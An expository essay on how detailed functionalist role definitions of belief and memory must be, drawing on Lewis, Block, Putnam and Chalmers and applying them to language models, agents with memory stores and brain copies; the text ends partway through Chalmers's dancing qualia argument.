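# How detailed must a functional role be? Beliefs and memories in AI systems

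## Defining beliefs and memories by their roles

Functionalism is the theory in the philosophy of mind that a state counts as a belief, a memory or a pain because of what it does in the system that has it, not because of what it is made of. The theory took shape in the 1960s, and philosophers have argued ever since about whether it is true and how to state it, including how detailed its descriptions of roles should be. A functionalist who says that a belief is whatever plays the belief role still has to say what that role includes, and a short description will fit many more systems than a long one. The choice seldom matters for ordinary human beings, but it matters a good deal for a computer program that stores an address and acts on it.

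### Role and realizer

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* introduces the idea by comparing mousetraps with diamonds. Anything that can catch or kill mice is a mousetrap, whether it is a spring and a bar, a box or a sheet of glue. A diamond, however, has to be carbon with a particular lattice, so no other crystal is a diamond, however hard and clear it is. Functionalists think that mental states, like mousetraps, are defined by what they do. A state's *functional role* consists of what typically causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with the system's other states. The *realizer* is the physical or computational state that plays the role. If nerve cells play a role in a person and circuits play the same role in a robot, that role has two realizers.

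Block (1996), in *What is Functionalism?*, describes a simple machine that receives 1s and announces whether the number received so far is odd or even. In state S1, a 1 makes it say "Odd" and go to state S2. In state S2, a 1 makes it say "Even" and go back to S1. These two rules are all there is to the nature of S1, so a machine could be in S1 whether it was built from gears or electronic parts.

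Block adds that a system realizes S1 and S2 only if it would also have done what the rules require for inputs that never arrived. Without this restriction, a system would qualify whenever an observer could pair its successive conditions with S1 and S2 after the fact. Even a bucket of water would qualify, since an observer can shout "one" at it twice and pair its condition at each moment with a state of the machine. Roles therefore depend partly on what a system *would* do, so a record of past behaviour alone cannot settle whether it has a given state.

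Functionalists also disagree about whether a word like "pain" or "belief" names the role or the thing that fills it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) calls these views role functionalism and realizer functionalism. On the first, a human and a robot with the same organization share the same mental state. On the second, the state is a neural event in the human and a circuit event in the robot. This report doesn't need to settle the dispute, because both sides can agree that a subject has a belief when something in the subject fills the role, even if they disagree about how much the role contains.

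### Beliefs and memories

Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, sort the causes and effects in belief's role into input conditions, output conditions and conditions on the internal role. Evidence typically produces a belief (input), the belief typically leads a person to act in ways that would satisfy her desires if it were true (output), and she treats its content as settled in reasoning (internal role). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) lists more specific clauses that functionalists have favoured. For instance, looking at a red shirt in good light typically causes the belief that the shirt is red, and believing something typically leads to asserting it when conditions favour sincerity.

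Such clauses need the word "typically" because people sometimes keep secrets. Beliefs also produce behaviour only in combination with other mental states. For example, someone who thinks it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. This was a persistent problem for behaviourism, the older theory that defined each mental state by dispositions to behave. Functionalists avoid it by including other mental states in the role.

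At any given moment, people are not thinking about most of what they believe. Harry, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, believes plaid ties are hideous but rarely thinks about them. His belief is *occurrent* while he is using the thought and *standing* the rest of the time. On a common picture, a standing belief is a stored representation that the subject can call up. Storage alone is not enough. The same entry imagines a robot that stores a sentence giving the chemical formula of water. The robot is a candidate for believing what the sentence says because it would retrieve the sentence when it is relevant and work out suitable answers from it. If nothing in the robot could ever reach the sentence, the robot would not be a candidate. Some beliefs also seem to have no stored sentence of their own. Most people believe that there are fewer than eleven planets, though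 few have ever framed the thought, and philosophers usually explain this by saying that the belief follows quickly from something those people have stored.

Memory and standing belief overlap but are not the same. Andonovski and Michaelian (2025), in *Memory*, describe memory as a capacity that lets past experience shape an agent's behaviour, and they list its usual stages as encoding, storage and retrieval. Psychologists separate *semantic* memory, which holds general knowledge, from *episodic* memory, which is for events in one's own past. Remembering that Budapest is the capital of Hungary is semantic, while remembering speaking at a conference there is episodic. Endel Tulving proposed the distinction in 1972, and Renoult and Rugg, in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, report that it remains a key concept in cognitive neuroscience.

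The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) explains that subject matter alone doesn't distinguish event memories from fact memories, because a person can remember an event from his own past as a fact. For example, he may remember that he visited the CN Tower as a child only because his parents told him so later. Some theorists therefore require an event memory to include a feeling of reliving the event, while others require it to seem to come from the experience. On either account, the role of an event memory contains something that the role of a fact memory lacks. Remembering where a museum is, a fact memory, is very close to having a standing belief about where it is. A visitor can still remember the address after forgetting the afternoon when she learned it.

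### The Ramsey-Lewis definition

Defining belief and desire by their roles seems circular, because the description of each role mentions the other state. David Lewis showed how to avoid this circularity in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), using a technique from the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

Lewis starts with a detective who says that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields, that Y set a bomb in the attic, that Z received a lead pipe from X, and so on. His listeners have never heard the names X, Y and Z before, but they can understand them from the story, because each name refers to whoever fills a particular role in it. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard are the only three people of whom the whole story is true, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. The detective defines all three names at once, without needing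 a prior definition of any of them.

Psychology can do the same for mental terms. Let T be a theory that relates mental states to sensory inputs, to behaviour and to one another, written as one long sentence:

T[t₁, …, tₙ]

Here t₁ to tₙ are the names of the mental states. Now replace each name with a variable, and say that something answers to the variables:

∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T[x₁, …, xₙ]

This is the *Ramsey sentence* of T. It contains no mental vocabulary, only logic, causal terms and words for inputs and outputs. If the seventeenth name in T stands for a particular belief, then in Block's version a subject has that belief when it has some set of states F₁ to Fₙ that together satisfy T and is in F₁₇. Lewis also required that only one set of states satisfy T.

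People can believe indefinitely many things, so T cannot have a separate name for each belief. Lewis proposed treating belief as a single relation between a person and a proposition, with clauses that generalize over propositions. He also allowed for small mistakes in a theory. If a detective's story puts Y in the attic twenty minutes too early, the story is true of nobody. But it is nearly true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and the names in it should still refer to them. Lewis called such a trio a *near-realization* and admitted that the notion is hard to analyse.

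Nothing in the method dictates what goes into T. Lewis used platitudes that everyone knows about the mind, which makes him a common-sense functionalist; psychofunctionalists use the findings of scientific psychology. The amount of causal detail in T is its *grain*, coarse if there is little and fine if there is much. Suppose someone adds a clause C. Any set of states that satisfies both T and C also satisfies T, but the reverse need not hold:

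∃x (T[x] and C[x]) implies ∃x T[x]

So adding a compulsory clause can shrink the class of systems that have the state or leave it unchanged, but it can never enlarge it. This doesn't hold if clauses are optional. Lewis allowed a system to qualify by satisfying *most* of the platitudes, and under that rule an extra clause can let a system in. A system that meets two platitudes out of four fails, but if a fifth is added that it also meets, it has three out of five and qualifies. A dispute about how detailed a role must be is therefore also a dispute about which clauses a system may miss.

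Block and the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a problem for the most detailed roles. One person who stubs a toe says "damn" and another says "darn". If T records that difference, their pains have different roles, and so do the desires and beliefs connected with those pains, so the two people share almost no mental states. Few people would accept a definition of belief on which two neighbours cannot both believe that it is noon. Block concludes that functionalists need a less fine-grained way of picking out states than the whole theory.

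### One belief at three grains

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) uses the example of Inga's belief that the Museum of Modern Art in New York is on 53rd Street. She hears of an exhibition there, recalls where the museum is, and walks to it.

On a coarse theory, Inga believes that the museum is on 53rd Street if she has states B and D such that printed or spoken reports of that address typically cause B, news of a good exhibition typically causes D, B and D together typically cause a walk to 53rd Street, and she is in B. B has the role of a belief and D the role of a desire. A slightly better version adds that B combines with her other beliefs, so that if she learns 53rd Street is closed to traffic, she will not take a taxi to the door. The theory does not specify how long B lasts or what might disturb it.

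The middle grain keeps those clauses and adds laws of human psychology. Andonovski and Michaelian mention several candidates. People remember information better when they process its meaning than when they attend only to its look or sound. Stored information decays, other information interferes with it, and a suitable cue can bring back what seemed lost. Under a theory with these clauses, Inga's memory of the address would have to weaken if she never used it, and the address would have to become harder to recall if she learned several other museums' addresses the same day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example from Fodor's 1968 work, a "memory trace" whose decay explains forgetting and responds to stress or emotion in distinctive ways. Any physical process that behaved as the theory says could count as trace decay, but a file that keeps every address unchanged for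 a decade does not behave that way.

Such laws may describe what belief *is*, or only how human beings happen to have beliefs. A person with an unusually durable memory breaks some of them, yet nobody concludes that she lacks beliefs. A defender of the middle grain can reply that she breaks only a few, and that a system that broke nearly all of them would have something other than beliefs.

At the finest grain, T describes the causal organization of Inga's brain part by part. It has a term for every component whose activity affects her behaviour, and it specifies how each one responds to the others. Another system satisfies T only if it has a matching component for each of hers, with matching causal relations. Philosophers call this correspondence a *fine-grained functional isomorphism*. T does not specify what the components are made of, so a silicon component that responded exactly as her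 nerve cell does would satisfy the same clause. But Inga's sister, who knows the address equally well, would not satisfy T, because her brain does not match Inga's part for part. It is therefore far more plausible that such a close match is sufficient for sharing Inga's belief than that it is necessary.

### Where an AI system can hold an address

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Information about the museum can be in any of three places in such a system, and its causes and effects depend on where it is.

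The *weights* are the numbers that determine how the model responds. Training on very large amounts of text sets them, and developers normally leave them fixed while people use the model. If the training text gave the museum's address often enough, the model will tend to answer "53rd Street" when a user asks where the museum is. The address is present in how a great many weights together shape the output, not in any single weight.

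The *context* is the text the model receives for its current response, such as the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. Suppose a user writes that the museum has moved to 60th Street for the summer. The model can then plan a route to 60th Street, although its weights still favour the old address. The news has no effect in a new conversation that doesn't include that sentence.

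A *memory store* is a set of notes or records outside the model. Software saves a note about the move, then finds it in a later conversation and places it in the context. The note can last for years, but it affects a response only if the software retrieves it. It thus resembles a standing belief in that it lasts while not in use. Whether this is enough for it to count as a belief depends on what else the role requires.

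Mandelbaum and Ballarini observe that much of the older literature counted thermostats and chess computers as believers only in a derivative sense, or on theories that treated belief as a matter of dispositions. They think language models might count as believers on a wider range of theories if the models' representations are complex enough.

### Four cases for comparison

Clark and Chalmers contrast Inga with Otto, a man with a failing memory who writes useful information in a notebook he always carries. Otto looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. He unquestionably has beliefs, so his case raises only the narrow question of whether an entry on paper can realize a standing belief.

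A chat model with no memory store has the address in its weights and sometimes also in its context. It can state the address and reason from it, but whatever a user tells it lasts only as long as the text remains in the context. The model also can't walk to the address, so anyone who applies the coarse role to it has to decide whether writing directions is enough like acting on a belief. They also have to decide whether anything in the model plays the role of the desire.

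A *language-model agent* is a language model joined to software that lets it act over many steps, for example by searching the web or booking a ticket. An agent with a memory store can record the museum's temporary address in March and use it in June to book a taxi there. This looks much like Otto with his notebook, except that it is not already settled that the system consulting the notes has any beliefs.

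In the remaining case, which is imaginary, engineers copy Inga's brain into a computer and connect the copy to a real or simulated body. Every component that matters to her behaviour has a digital counterpart with the same causal relations to the others. The copy satisfies the coarse role, forgets addresses as Inga does, and matches her part by part, differing only in material. Someone who denies that the copy believes the museum is on 53rd Street cannot object that causal detail is missing, so they must hold that something other than functional role matters to belief.

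## The first choices of detail, 1967 to 1981

One of the first detailed versions of functionalism already had a problem with its level of detail. In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Putnam (1975) proposed that pain is a state of an organism's functional organization rather than a physical or chemical state of its brain. A brain-state theorist has to find a single physical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all share when they are in pain, and that a creature incapable of pain could not be in. The brain-state theory fails if even one mental state, such as hunger, has different physical correlates in a mammal and an octopus.

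Functional organization looked like a better candidate because people already identify hunger and thirst by behaviour. Nobody would call an animal thirsty if it didn't seem to be trying to drink, or if drinking did nothing to satisfy it. Any two thirsty animals will therefore have roughly similar organizations. Putnam conceded that the limits of this similarity were wide and ill defined, but he used an exact device to describe organizations.

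### Why a whole table is too fine

That device was the *machine table*. It lists a system's possible states and specifies, for each state and each input, what the system will do and which state it will enter next. Block (1978), in *Troubles with Functionalism*, gives the table of a machine that sells Coke for ten cents:

| Input | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel (5 cents) | Give nothing; go to S2 | Give a Coke; go to S1 |
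| Dime (10 cents) | Give a Coke; stay in S1 | Give a Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

In the simplest kind of machine functionalism, S1 would be the desire for a dime and S2 the desire for a nickel. Machine functionalists define people's mental states in the same way, with a far longer table, though nobody thinks a drinks machine desires anything. Putnam's tables also gave probabilities for outputs and next states, so a creature in a given state might do any of several things.

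In *What Psychological States are Not*, Block and Fodor (1972) examined the claim that each psychological state is one of the states in an organism's best table. Their main objection, which lies behind the earlier example of "damn" and "darn", concerns the rule that two table states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs and the same next states.

Suppose a second drinks machine differs from the first in only one cell, so that it keeps the change when it receives a dime in its second state. The second states of the two machines are then different, because they give different outputs for the same coin. The first states must also differ, because a nickel takes one machine to a state that gives change for a dime and the other to a state that doesn't. The two machines therefore have no state in common, even though they agree in three cells out of four.

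The result holds for larger tables too. If two machines share a state, they must also share every state it can eventually lead to. So if each state in a table can eventually lead to every other, two machines that share one state share them all. Suppose Inga thinks the museum closes at five and her sister thinks it closes at six. They will answer at least one question differently, so their tables differ. If their beliefs are table states, and any of their states of mind can eventually lead to any other, the sisters share no beliefs, not even the belief that the museum is on 53rd Street.

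Block and Fodor had other objections about belief in particular. A machine is in only one table state at a time, whereas a person has many beliefs at once, most of which they aren't thinking about at that moment. A table is also a finite list, but apart from limits of memory and lifespan, there seems to be no end to what a person could believe, such as that 1 + 1 = 2 or that 2 + 2 = 4. Block and Fodor allowed that a belief might correspond to a more abstract property that many different tables could have. That would let the sisters agree about the address, but functionalists would still have to decide which property it is, and a machine table doesn't determine that.

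### Common sense and scientific psychology

Lewis and the philosopher David Armstrong looked to common sense for a description of the right roles. In 1968 Armstrong defined a mental state as a state of a person "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour", a formula that *Troubles with Functionalism* quotes. He used "behaviour" to mean physical movement, because the definition would be circular if the word already implied a mind. Lewis, whose method of definition Section 1 described, admitted only platitudes that everyone knows and that everyone knows everyone else knows. His theory could therefore include the fact that people who want to see an exhibition tend to go where they believe it is, but not a laboratory curve showing how quickly they forget the address.

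Block contrasted this common-sense functionalism with psychofunctionalism, which takes the roles from scientific psychology. If psychologists are right that human memory involves storage mechanisms, processes that search lists and processes that compare items, then a state's relations to those mechanisms and processes are part of the role that makes it a memory, even if nobody is ever conscious of them.

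Ignoring differences over what counts as an input or output, he arranged the resulting kinds of equivalence in a hierarchy. Systems that match in their scientific psychology also match in their common-sense psychology, and systems that match in their common-sense psychology also behave alike. The reverse doesn't hold at either step.

He thought the scientific version handled some cases better. If surgeons removed people's brains for cleaning and kept them connected to their bodies by radio, an accident could destroy one patient's body while the brain was out. The brain would then be connected to sense organs but to nothing that moves. It would satisfy hardly any platitudes about what people do, yet it could plausibly go on believing and remembering much as before. A psychofunctionalist can count nerve signals as the outputs if the science supports doing so, but a theory made of platitudes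 provides no way to decide what counts as an output.

Defenders of common sense can reply in two ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that platitudes need not be things people can recite at once, since patient questioning may bring out distinctions they already recognize. Common sense can also absorb scientific findings as they become widely known. The second reply helps less than the first, because if common sense may absorb anything psychologists discover, it will eventually include the laws that were supposed to separate the two theories.

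### Block's dilemma

*Troubles with Functionalism* argues that every version of functionalism either ascribes mental states to things that lack them, which the paper calls *liberalism*, or denies mental states to things that have them, which it calls *chauvinism*.

A very short theory could be too liberal. Suppose pain is whatever state results from skin damage and causes both a cry of "ouch" and a state of worry, and worry wrinkles the brow. An engineer could satisfy this theory by building a device with artificial skin, a movable brow, a recording and two internal states. A longer theory would exclude the device, so Block needed a case that would also be a problem for long theories.

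Block imagined that the government of China organizes its population, then about a billion, to control an artificial body for an hour by realizing one person's machine table. Each citizen has a two-way radio and a single trivial task, corresponding to one cell of the table. Satellites display a letter for the current state. When a citizen's letter is displayed and his assigned input signal arrives from the body, he sends an output signal back and changes the letter. The body would behave as the original person would, and would also have done so if the inputs had been different. Machine functionalism implies that this system has the person's mental states. Block found that absurd, or at least doubtful enough that functionalists needed to give a reason for accepting it.

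The doubt was strongest for *qualia*, the felt qualities of pain or of seeing red, and Block was less worried about belief and memory. He considered a second system of little men, one that fits every true theory of human psychology. Suppose psychologists eventually conclude that remembering something is having stored a sentence-like object that expresses it. If one of the little men has stored such an object, there is reason to say that the system remembers. The example therefore does not show that memory requires more than a sufficiently detailed role, and anyone who uses it against the idea that machines have beliefs needs a further argument.

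The other half of the dilemma does concern belief. Suppose that people meet Martians who are roughly like humans by common-sense standards. The two species trade, read each other's novels and study each other's scientific journals. Their psychologists then find that the underlying processes differ as much as two designs for the same job could. The species differ in how much they store and how much they work out afresh, and in whether they reason from many axioms with few rules or from few axioms with many rules. Psychofunctionalism based on human psychology implies that the Martians believe nothing, not even the results they publish. Block called this crude human chauvinism. He accepted that matching human psychology is sufficient for having beliefs, but saw no reason to think it necessary.

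The descriptions of inputs and outputs raise the same difficulty. Descriptions that mention arms and legs exclude intelligent creatures shaped like snakes, and those that mention nerve signals exclude anything without nerves. But if a system only needs to have some inputs and outputs, the economy of Bolivia could count as having a mind. A rich eccentric could manipulate it until its credits, debits and growth rates were related in the same way as his own mental states. Block took it as given that the economy would still have no mind.

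### Whether a middle grain escapes

The obvious compromise is a theory that contains more than platitudes but leaves out anything specific to humans. Putnam had hoped for psychological laws that would hold across species, and thought they would show which kind of organization each mental state requires. Block called such a science *universal psychology* and agreed that, if it was possible, it would avoid both mistakes, because its laws would cover Martians as well as humans but exclude drinks machines and national economies.

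To find the laws of a universal psychology, psychologists would first have to decide which creatures to study. If they included only creatures that satisfy the platitudes, universal psychology would have the same faults as common-sense functionalism. They could instead start with cases that seem clear, look for laws that cover most of them, and correct the list as they went, as geneticists and linguists did. Block thought this might work, but he expected the results to depend partly on which creatures turned up first, and to include a family of belief-like states where human psychology has only belief. Many possible cases would remain undecided. He concluded in 1978 that nobody could yet tell whether such a science was possible.

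So a middle level of detail avoids the dilemma only if some psychological laws hold for both humans and Martians. The laws of human forgetting and interference are not enough, because none of them might hold for Martians.

Functionalists have made several other replies:

- **Accept the charge of chauvinism.** According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many psychofunctionalists think it right to ascribe the same mental states only to creatures that are psychologically similar. This is easier to accept if the Martians have something close to belief than if they have no mental life at all.
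- **Exclude systems whose parts have minds.** Putnam stipulated that an organism that feels pain can't be divided into parts that each have the right organization for pain, so a swarm of bees would not be one sufferer. Block answered with a traveller whose body gradually fills with imitation atoms, in which tiny crewed spaceships do the work of electrons, protons and other particles. Her brain works just as before, so it is hard to believe that she has stopped feeling pain.
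- **Add physiology to the theory.** Block attributes this proposal to the philosopher William Lycan. It excludes the population of China, but it also excludes the Martians.
- **Require states to have the right purpose.** Citizens with radios are not *for* believing anything, whereas parts of a brain arguably are. If purposes come from evolution, however, a person whose grandparents came together by chance from particles in a swamp would have no contentful thoughts, and Block thinks that any theory with this consequence should be rejected.

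The last three replies add requirements to the role to exclude unwanted systems, but each addition risks also excluding a system that thinks. The dilemma is less severe for someone who wants a theory of belief and not of pain, because they can agree that the population of China might remember an address without feeling anything, and then use a role coarse enough to include Martians.

### The machine that looks up its answers

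A coarse role might still seem too close to behaviourism, because if the Martians' inner workings don't matter, perhaps no inner workings do. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine designed to show that inner workings do matter. It argues against the view that a system is intelligent, in the sense of having thought or reason, if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

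Two parties can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Block imagined a huge team of programmers listing all those in which one party's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what one particular person, say Aunt Bertha, would have said. When a judge types a first sentence, a machine that stores the list finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on for the whole hour. The machine replies sensibly to whatever the judge types, yet Block thought that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking before the conversation began.

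Nobody could build the machine. Even if a judge had only a thousand sentences to choose from at each of twenty turns, the programmers would need replies for 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, different conversations, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. The objection to the definition still stands, because the definition says that anything with the capacity would be intelligent, including a machine nobody could build.

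Block denied that he was being chauvinistic about machines. He claimed only that at least one kind of processing rules out intelligence, not that intelligence requires the kind found in humans, so the Martians can still count as intelligent. The argument also doesn't rule out every machine that people program. If engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, the resulting intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is her own even if her parents helped produce it. Block said that his machine lacked a certain richness of processing and regretted that he couldn't say more about what that richness was.

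David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, two later defenders of common-sense functionalism, replied that common sense already includes coarse requirements on what happens inside a believer. According to its platitudes, beliefs cause other beliefs and combine with desires to cause actions, though none of the platitudes is about memory traces or nerve cells. The reply fits Block's own 1978 account of functionalism, on which a system could have all the right inputs and outputs and still lack a desire because its internal states were not related in the right way.

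The museum example shows what such a requirement might exclude. Inga's belief about the address causes her answer when a tourist asks where the museum is, her choice of bus, and her surprise at finding a car park on the site. If the belief changed, all three would change. Nothing in the lookup machine plays the belief's role in both giving the address and recommending a bus, because the two sentences are separate entries. Someone could alter the address in every stored conversation that opens with a request for it, and the machine would still recommend the same bus to anyone who opened by asking for directions.

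One objection is that the machine does keep track of the conversation so far. If the judge announces that the museum has moved to 60th Street, the machine will then search only conversations that contain the announcement, and its later replies will take it into account. The announcement has therefore put the machine in a state that affects many answers. But this one state would have to play the roles of all Aunt Bertha's beliefs and desires together, whereas the common-sense theory describes many states that can change separately and combine to produce new results. The lookup machine never combines anything, because the programmers wrote down each result in advance. Common sense doesn't settle exactly how separate the states must be, so some cases will remain unclear, but the lookup machine clearly doesn't qualify. A coarse role therefore requires more than the right behaviour, though much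 less than a human psychology.

### What each version would ask of a language model

A machine table can easily describe a language model with fixed weights. The text so far can serve as the current state, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Identifying beliefs with these states would be useless, because any two conversations that differ by a word put the model in different states, and it could never have the same belief about the museum in both. A little more training would also change the probabilities after almost any text, so the new model would share almost no states with the old one.

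Under common-sense functionalism, whether the model has beliefs depends on whether it has internal states that are produced by information about the world, combine with one another, and serve many purposes. If it believes that the museum is at a particular address, it should draw on a common internal state when it gives the address, plans a route there, and recognizes that a conflicting address must be wrong. Three good answers alone don't show that it does. Whether writing directions counts as acting on a belief remains open, but requiring arms and legs would be a mistake for the same reason it was with snakes.

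No language model can work entirely like the lookup machine. A model with a trillion (10¹²) weights can't store separate replies to 10⁶⁰ conversations, so it has to construct many of its replies. That removes one reason for denying that it has beliefs, but the model might construct its replies using a large collection of unconnected shortcuts rather than states with the right roles.

Psychofunctionalism requires more than common sense does. If human psychology sets the standard, a model has to store, lose and retrieve information according to the laws that govern human memory, so a model that meets every common-sense requirement might still fail. If universal psychology sets the standard, the answer depends on whether language models belong among the cases from which psychologists draw the laws. People who disagree about whether models have beliefs will also disagree about whether to include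 them.

Block's remarks about imitation apply under any of these standards. He argued that if the only reason to ascribe a mind to a system is that somebody built it to match human beings, then differences between its inner processing and ours are reasons to doubt that it has one. If such a system winces, the best explanation may be that its makers copied human wincing. Developers train language models on text that people wrote, so a model's remark that it remembers an address is weak evidence that it does. Similar remarks from the Martians would be better evidence, because nobody designed the Martians to resemble humans.

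## Fine-grained isomorphism and substrate independence since 1995

A complete copy of a brain obeys every psychological law that the original obeys, so it avoids the problem of choosing which laws belong in a role. Three years before he and Andy Clark introduced Inga and Otto, Chalmers (1995) argued in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that such a copy would also have the original's conscious experiences, whatever it was made of. The argument concerns experience and assumes a view of belief, so its consequences for machine beliefs need separate treatment.

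### The principle and its grain

According to the *principle of organizational invariance*, if a system has conscious experiences, any other system with the same functional organization, at a fine enough grain, has experiences that feel exactly the same. Chalmers specifies a functional organization by listing its components, the possible states of each one, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the inputs and on the previous states of all the components. Similar rules determine the outputs, and nothing else about the components matters to the functional organization.

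A brain's organization can be described at many levels. Chalmers counts a level as fine enough if it fixes all of a system's behavioural capacities and dispositions. A description with the two hemispheres as its only components would be too coarse, because it would reveal almost nothing about what the person would do. He thinks the level of single neurons is probably fine enough for a brain, and that a coarser one might be. Two systems are *functional isomorphs* if they have the same organization at a fine enough level and are in corresponding states. Their states must correspond because a sleeping twin doesn't share the experiences of a twin who is awake.

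Isomorphs always behave alike, but they must also have matching components. Block's lookup machine could say everything Aunt Bertha would say, yet it is not her isomorph because none of its components match hers.

### Describing a system by its parts

The machine tables of the 1960s are badly suited to describing this kind of organization, because each state is a single label with no internal structure. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, illustrates the problem with two machines. One prints 0 whatever number it receives. The other works out whether the number is prime, then prints 0 either way.

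If the simple machine also keeps a record of all its inputs and has a dial with spare settings, every sequence of inputs leaves it in a different physical condition. An observer can pair each condition with the state that the prime-testing machine would have reached after the same inputs, and can use the dial to cover any states left over. Under this pairing the simple machine satisfies the prime-tester's whole table, even for inputs that never arrive, so Block's rule against the bucket of water doesn't exclude it. Likewise, anyone who behaved as Inga does and carried a video camera and a dial would satisfy her table, so functionalism would hardly differ from behaviourism.

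Chalmers therefore proposed the *combinatorial-state automaton*, or CSA, which describes a system's overall state as a list of component states and gives a rule for each component. Imagine a very simple museum-goer with two components. A holds an address, either 53 or 60, and W holds 1 if the machine wants to go out and 0 if it doesn't. At each step the machine receives one message or none, and it follows these rules:

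- A′ = the street named in the message, if it names one; otherwise A
- W′ = 1 if the message announces a good exhibition; otherwise 0
- Output = walk to street A if W = 1; otherwise stay at home

A and W are the old component states, and A′ and W′ are the new ones. If the machine starts in [53, 0] and receives news of an exhibition, it stays at home for one step and goes into [53, 1]. If no message arrives at the next step, it walks to 53rd Street and returns to [53, 0]. If it had started in [60, 0], the same news would have sent it to 60th Street.

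An ordinary table could describe this behaviour with four unstructured states. But a physical system that implements the CSA must have a separate region for each component, and the rules must hold for every combination of component states, including those that never occur. An engineer could change the address from 53 to 60 without changing the other component, and the machine would walk to 60th Street the next time it went out. The simple machine's record of past inputs does not divide into parts that someone could vary separately.

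This requirement becomes very demanding in larger systems. A CSA with 1,000 components, each with ten possible states, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ overall states, and a system that implements it must respond correctly in all of them. One can still cheat by storing the history of the whole system in every component. With three components, each record triples in length at every step, so after 100 steps it is 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) times its original length. Such a system would soon be bigger than the known universe. Chalmers left open how to exclude these systems in principle as well as in practice.

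A CSA for Inga's brain might have one component for each neuron, and any system that implemented it would be her functional isomorph.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers's fading qualia argument begins by supposing that the principle is false and that a silicon isomorph of a conscious person, called Robot, experiences nothing. The person is at a basketball game, with a throbbing headache, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms. Surgeons replace one of his neurons with a chip that does exactly what the neuron did. Transducers convert the electrical and chemical signals from neighbouring cells into digital signals for the chip, and convert its output back. The surgeons then replace the neuron next to it and connect the two chips directly. They continue until no neurons are left. The organization stays the same throughout, so the person behaves identically at every stage,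 and by the end he is a copy of Robot.

He began with vivid experiences and now, by assumption, has none. If they vanished all at once, then replacing a single neuron ended them all, and the surgeons could switch them on and off by swapping the neuron and the chip. Chalmers rejects this possibility because it would require a sudden jump in the laws of nature, unlike any that physicists know of, at an arbitrary point.

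The alternative is that experience faded gradually. Halfway through, the patient, now called Joe, sees tepid pink where he used to see bright red, and hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble. Joe still says the uniforms are bright, because he is an isomorph of the original spectator. If judgments depend on how a system functions, he also judges that they are bright. He is conscious and thinks clearly, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers considers this very implausible too. Some blind patients deny that they are blind, but their reasoning is impaired and Joe's isn't. The most plausible conclusion is that the experiences never faded, so Robot has them as well.

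In John Searle's version of the operation, the patient knows that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but he hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. His beliefs about his experience are true, but they can't affect what he says. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient could be these new beliefs. The remaining neurons are doing what they always did, and Searle surely didn't mean that the chips held the beliefs. The patient would have to gain a belief such as "I can't see anything" without any change in how his brain was working.

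Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, offers a way to reject both sudden disappearance and fading. Suppose that an experience is a certain pattern of *brain* activity. As chips replace Joe's neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that the thing in his skull is a brain. Mogensen compares this with gradually replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold. At some point it is indeterminate whether there is still a bronze statue of Aristotle, but there is never a bronze statue of anybody else. Similarly, it becomes indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but he certainly doesn't have a duller one, so no one who is definitely conscious is wrong about what he experiences.

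This solution also assumes that the pattern is holistic, so that replacing only the neurons for vision doesn't leave someone who can definitely hear and definitely can't see. And it assumes that there are borderline cases of consciousness, which Chalmers and many others find hard to accept. Mogensen answers that consciousness presumably evolved by small steps, and that a sharp boundary somewhere in that history would be incredible. The reply shows that people who already think consciousness needs a brain can keep their view with less implausible consequences than Chalmers claimed, though it doesn't show that their view is correct.

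### A switch between two circuits

Even if the fading argument succeeds, Robot might see blue where the original spectator sees red. Intermediate patients would then see shades in between, and they need not be badly wrong about anything, because they could still tell apart all the colours that the original spectator can. Chalmers's dancing qualia argument addresses this possibility.

Suppose that the silicon isomorph does see blue, and divide the replacement into ten equal stages. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to lead from one to the other, so at least one stage must change the experience noticeably. The patients just before and just after that stage differ only in one circuit, which makes up a tenth of the system. Surgeons build the silicon version of that circuit, install it beside the neural one in the earlier patient's head, and add a switch. When they flip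 it, he becomes the later patient in every relevant respect, and the apple on his desk goes from looking red to looking blue. They can switch the colour back and forth as often as they like. But his organization is the same in both positions, so he never exclaims, pauses or thinks that something odd has happened. Chalmers finds it absurd that a rational person who was paying full attention could miss so large a change.

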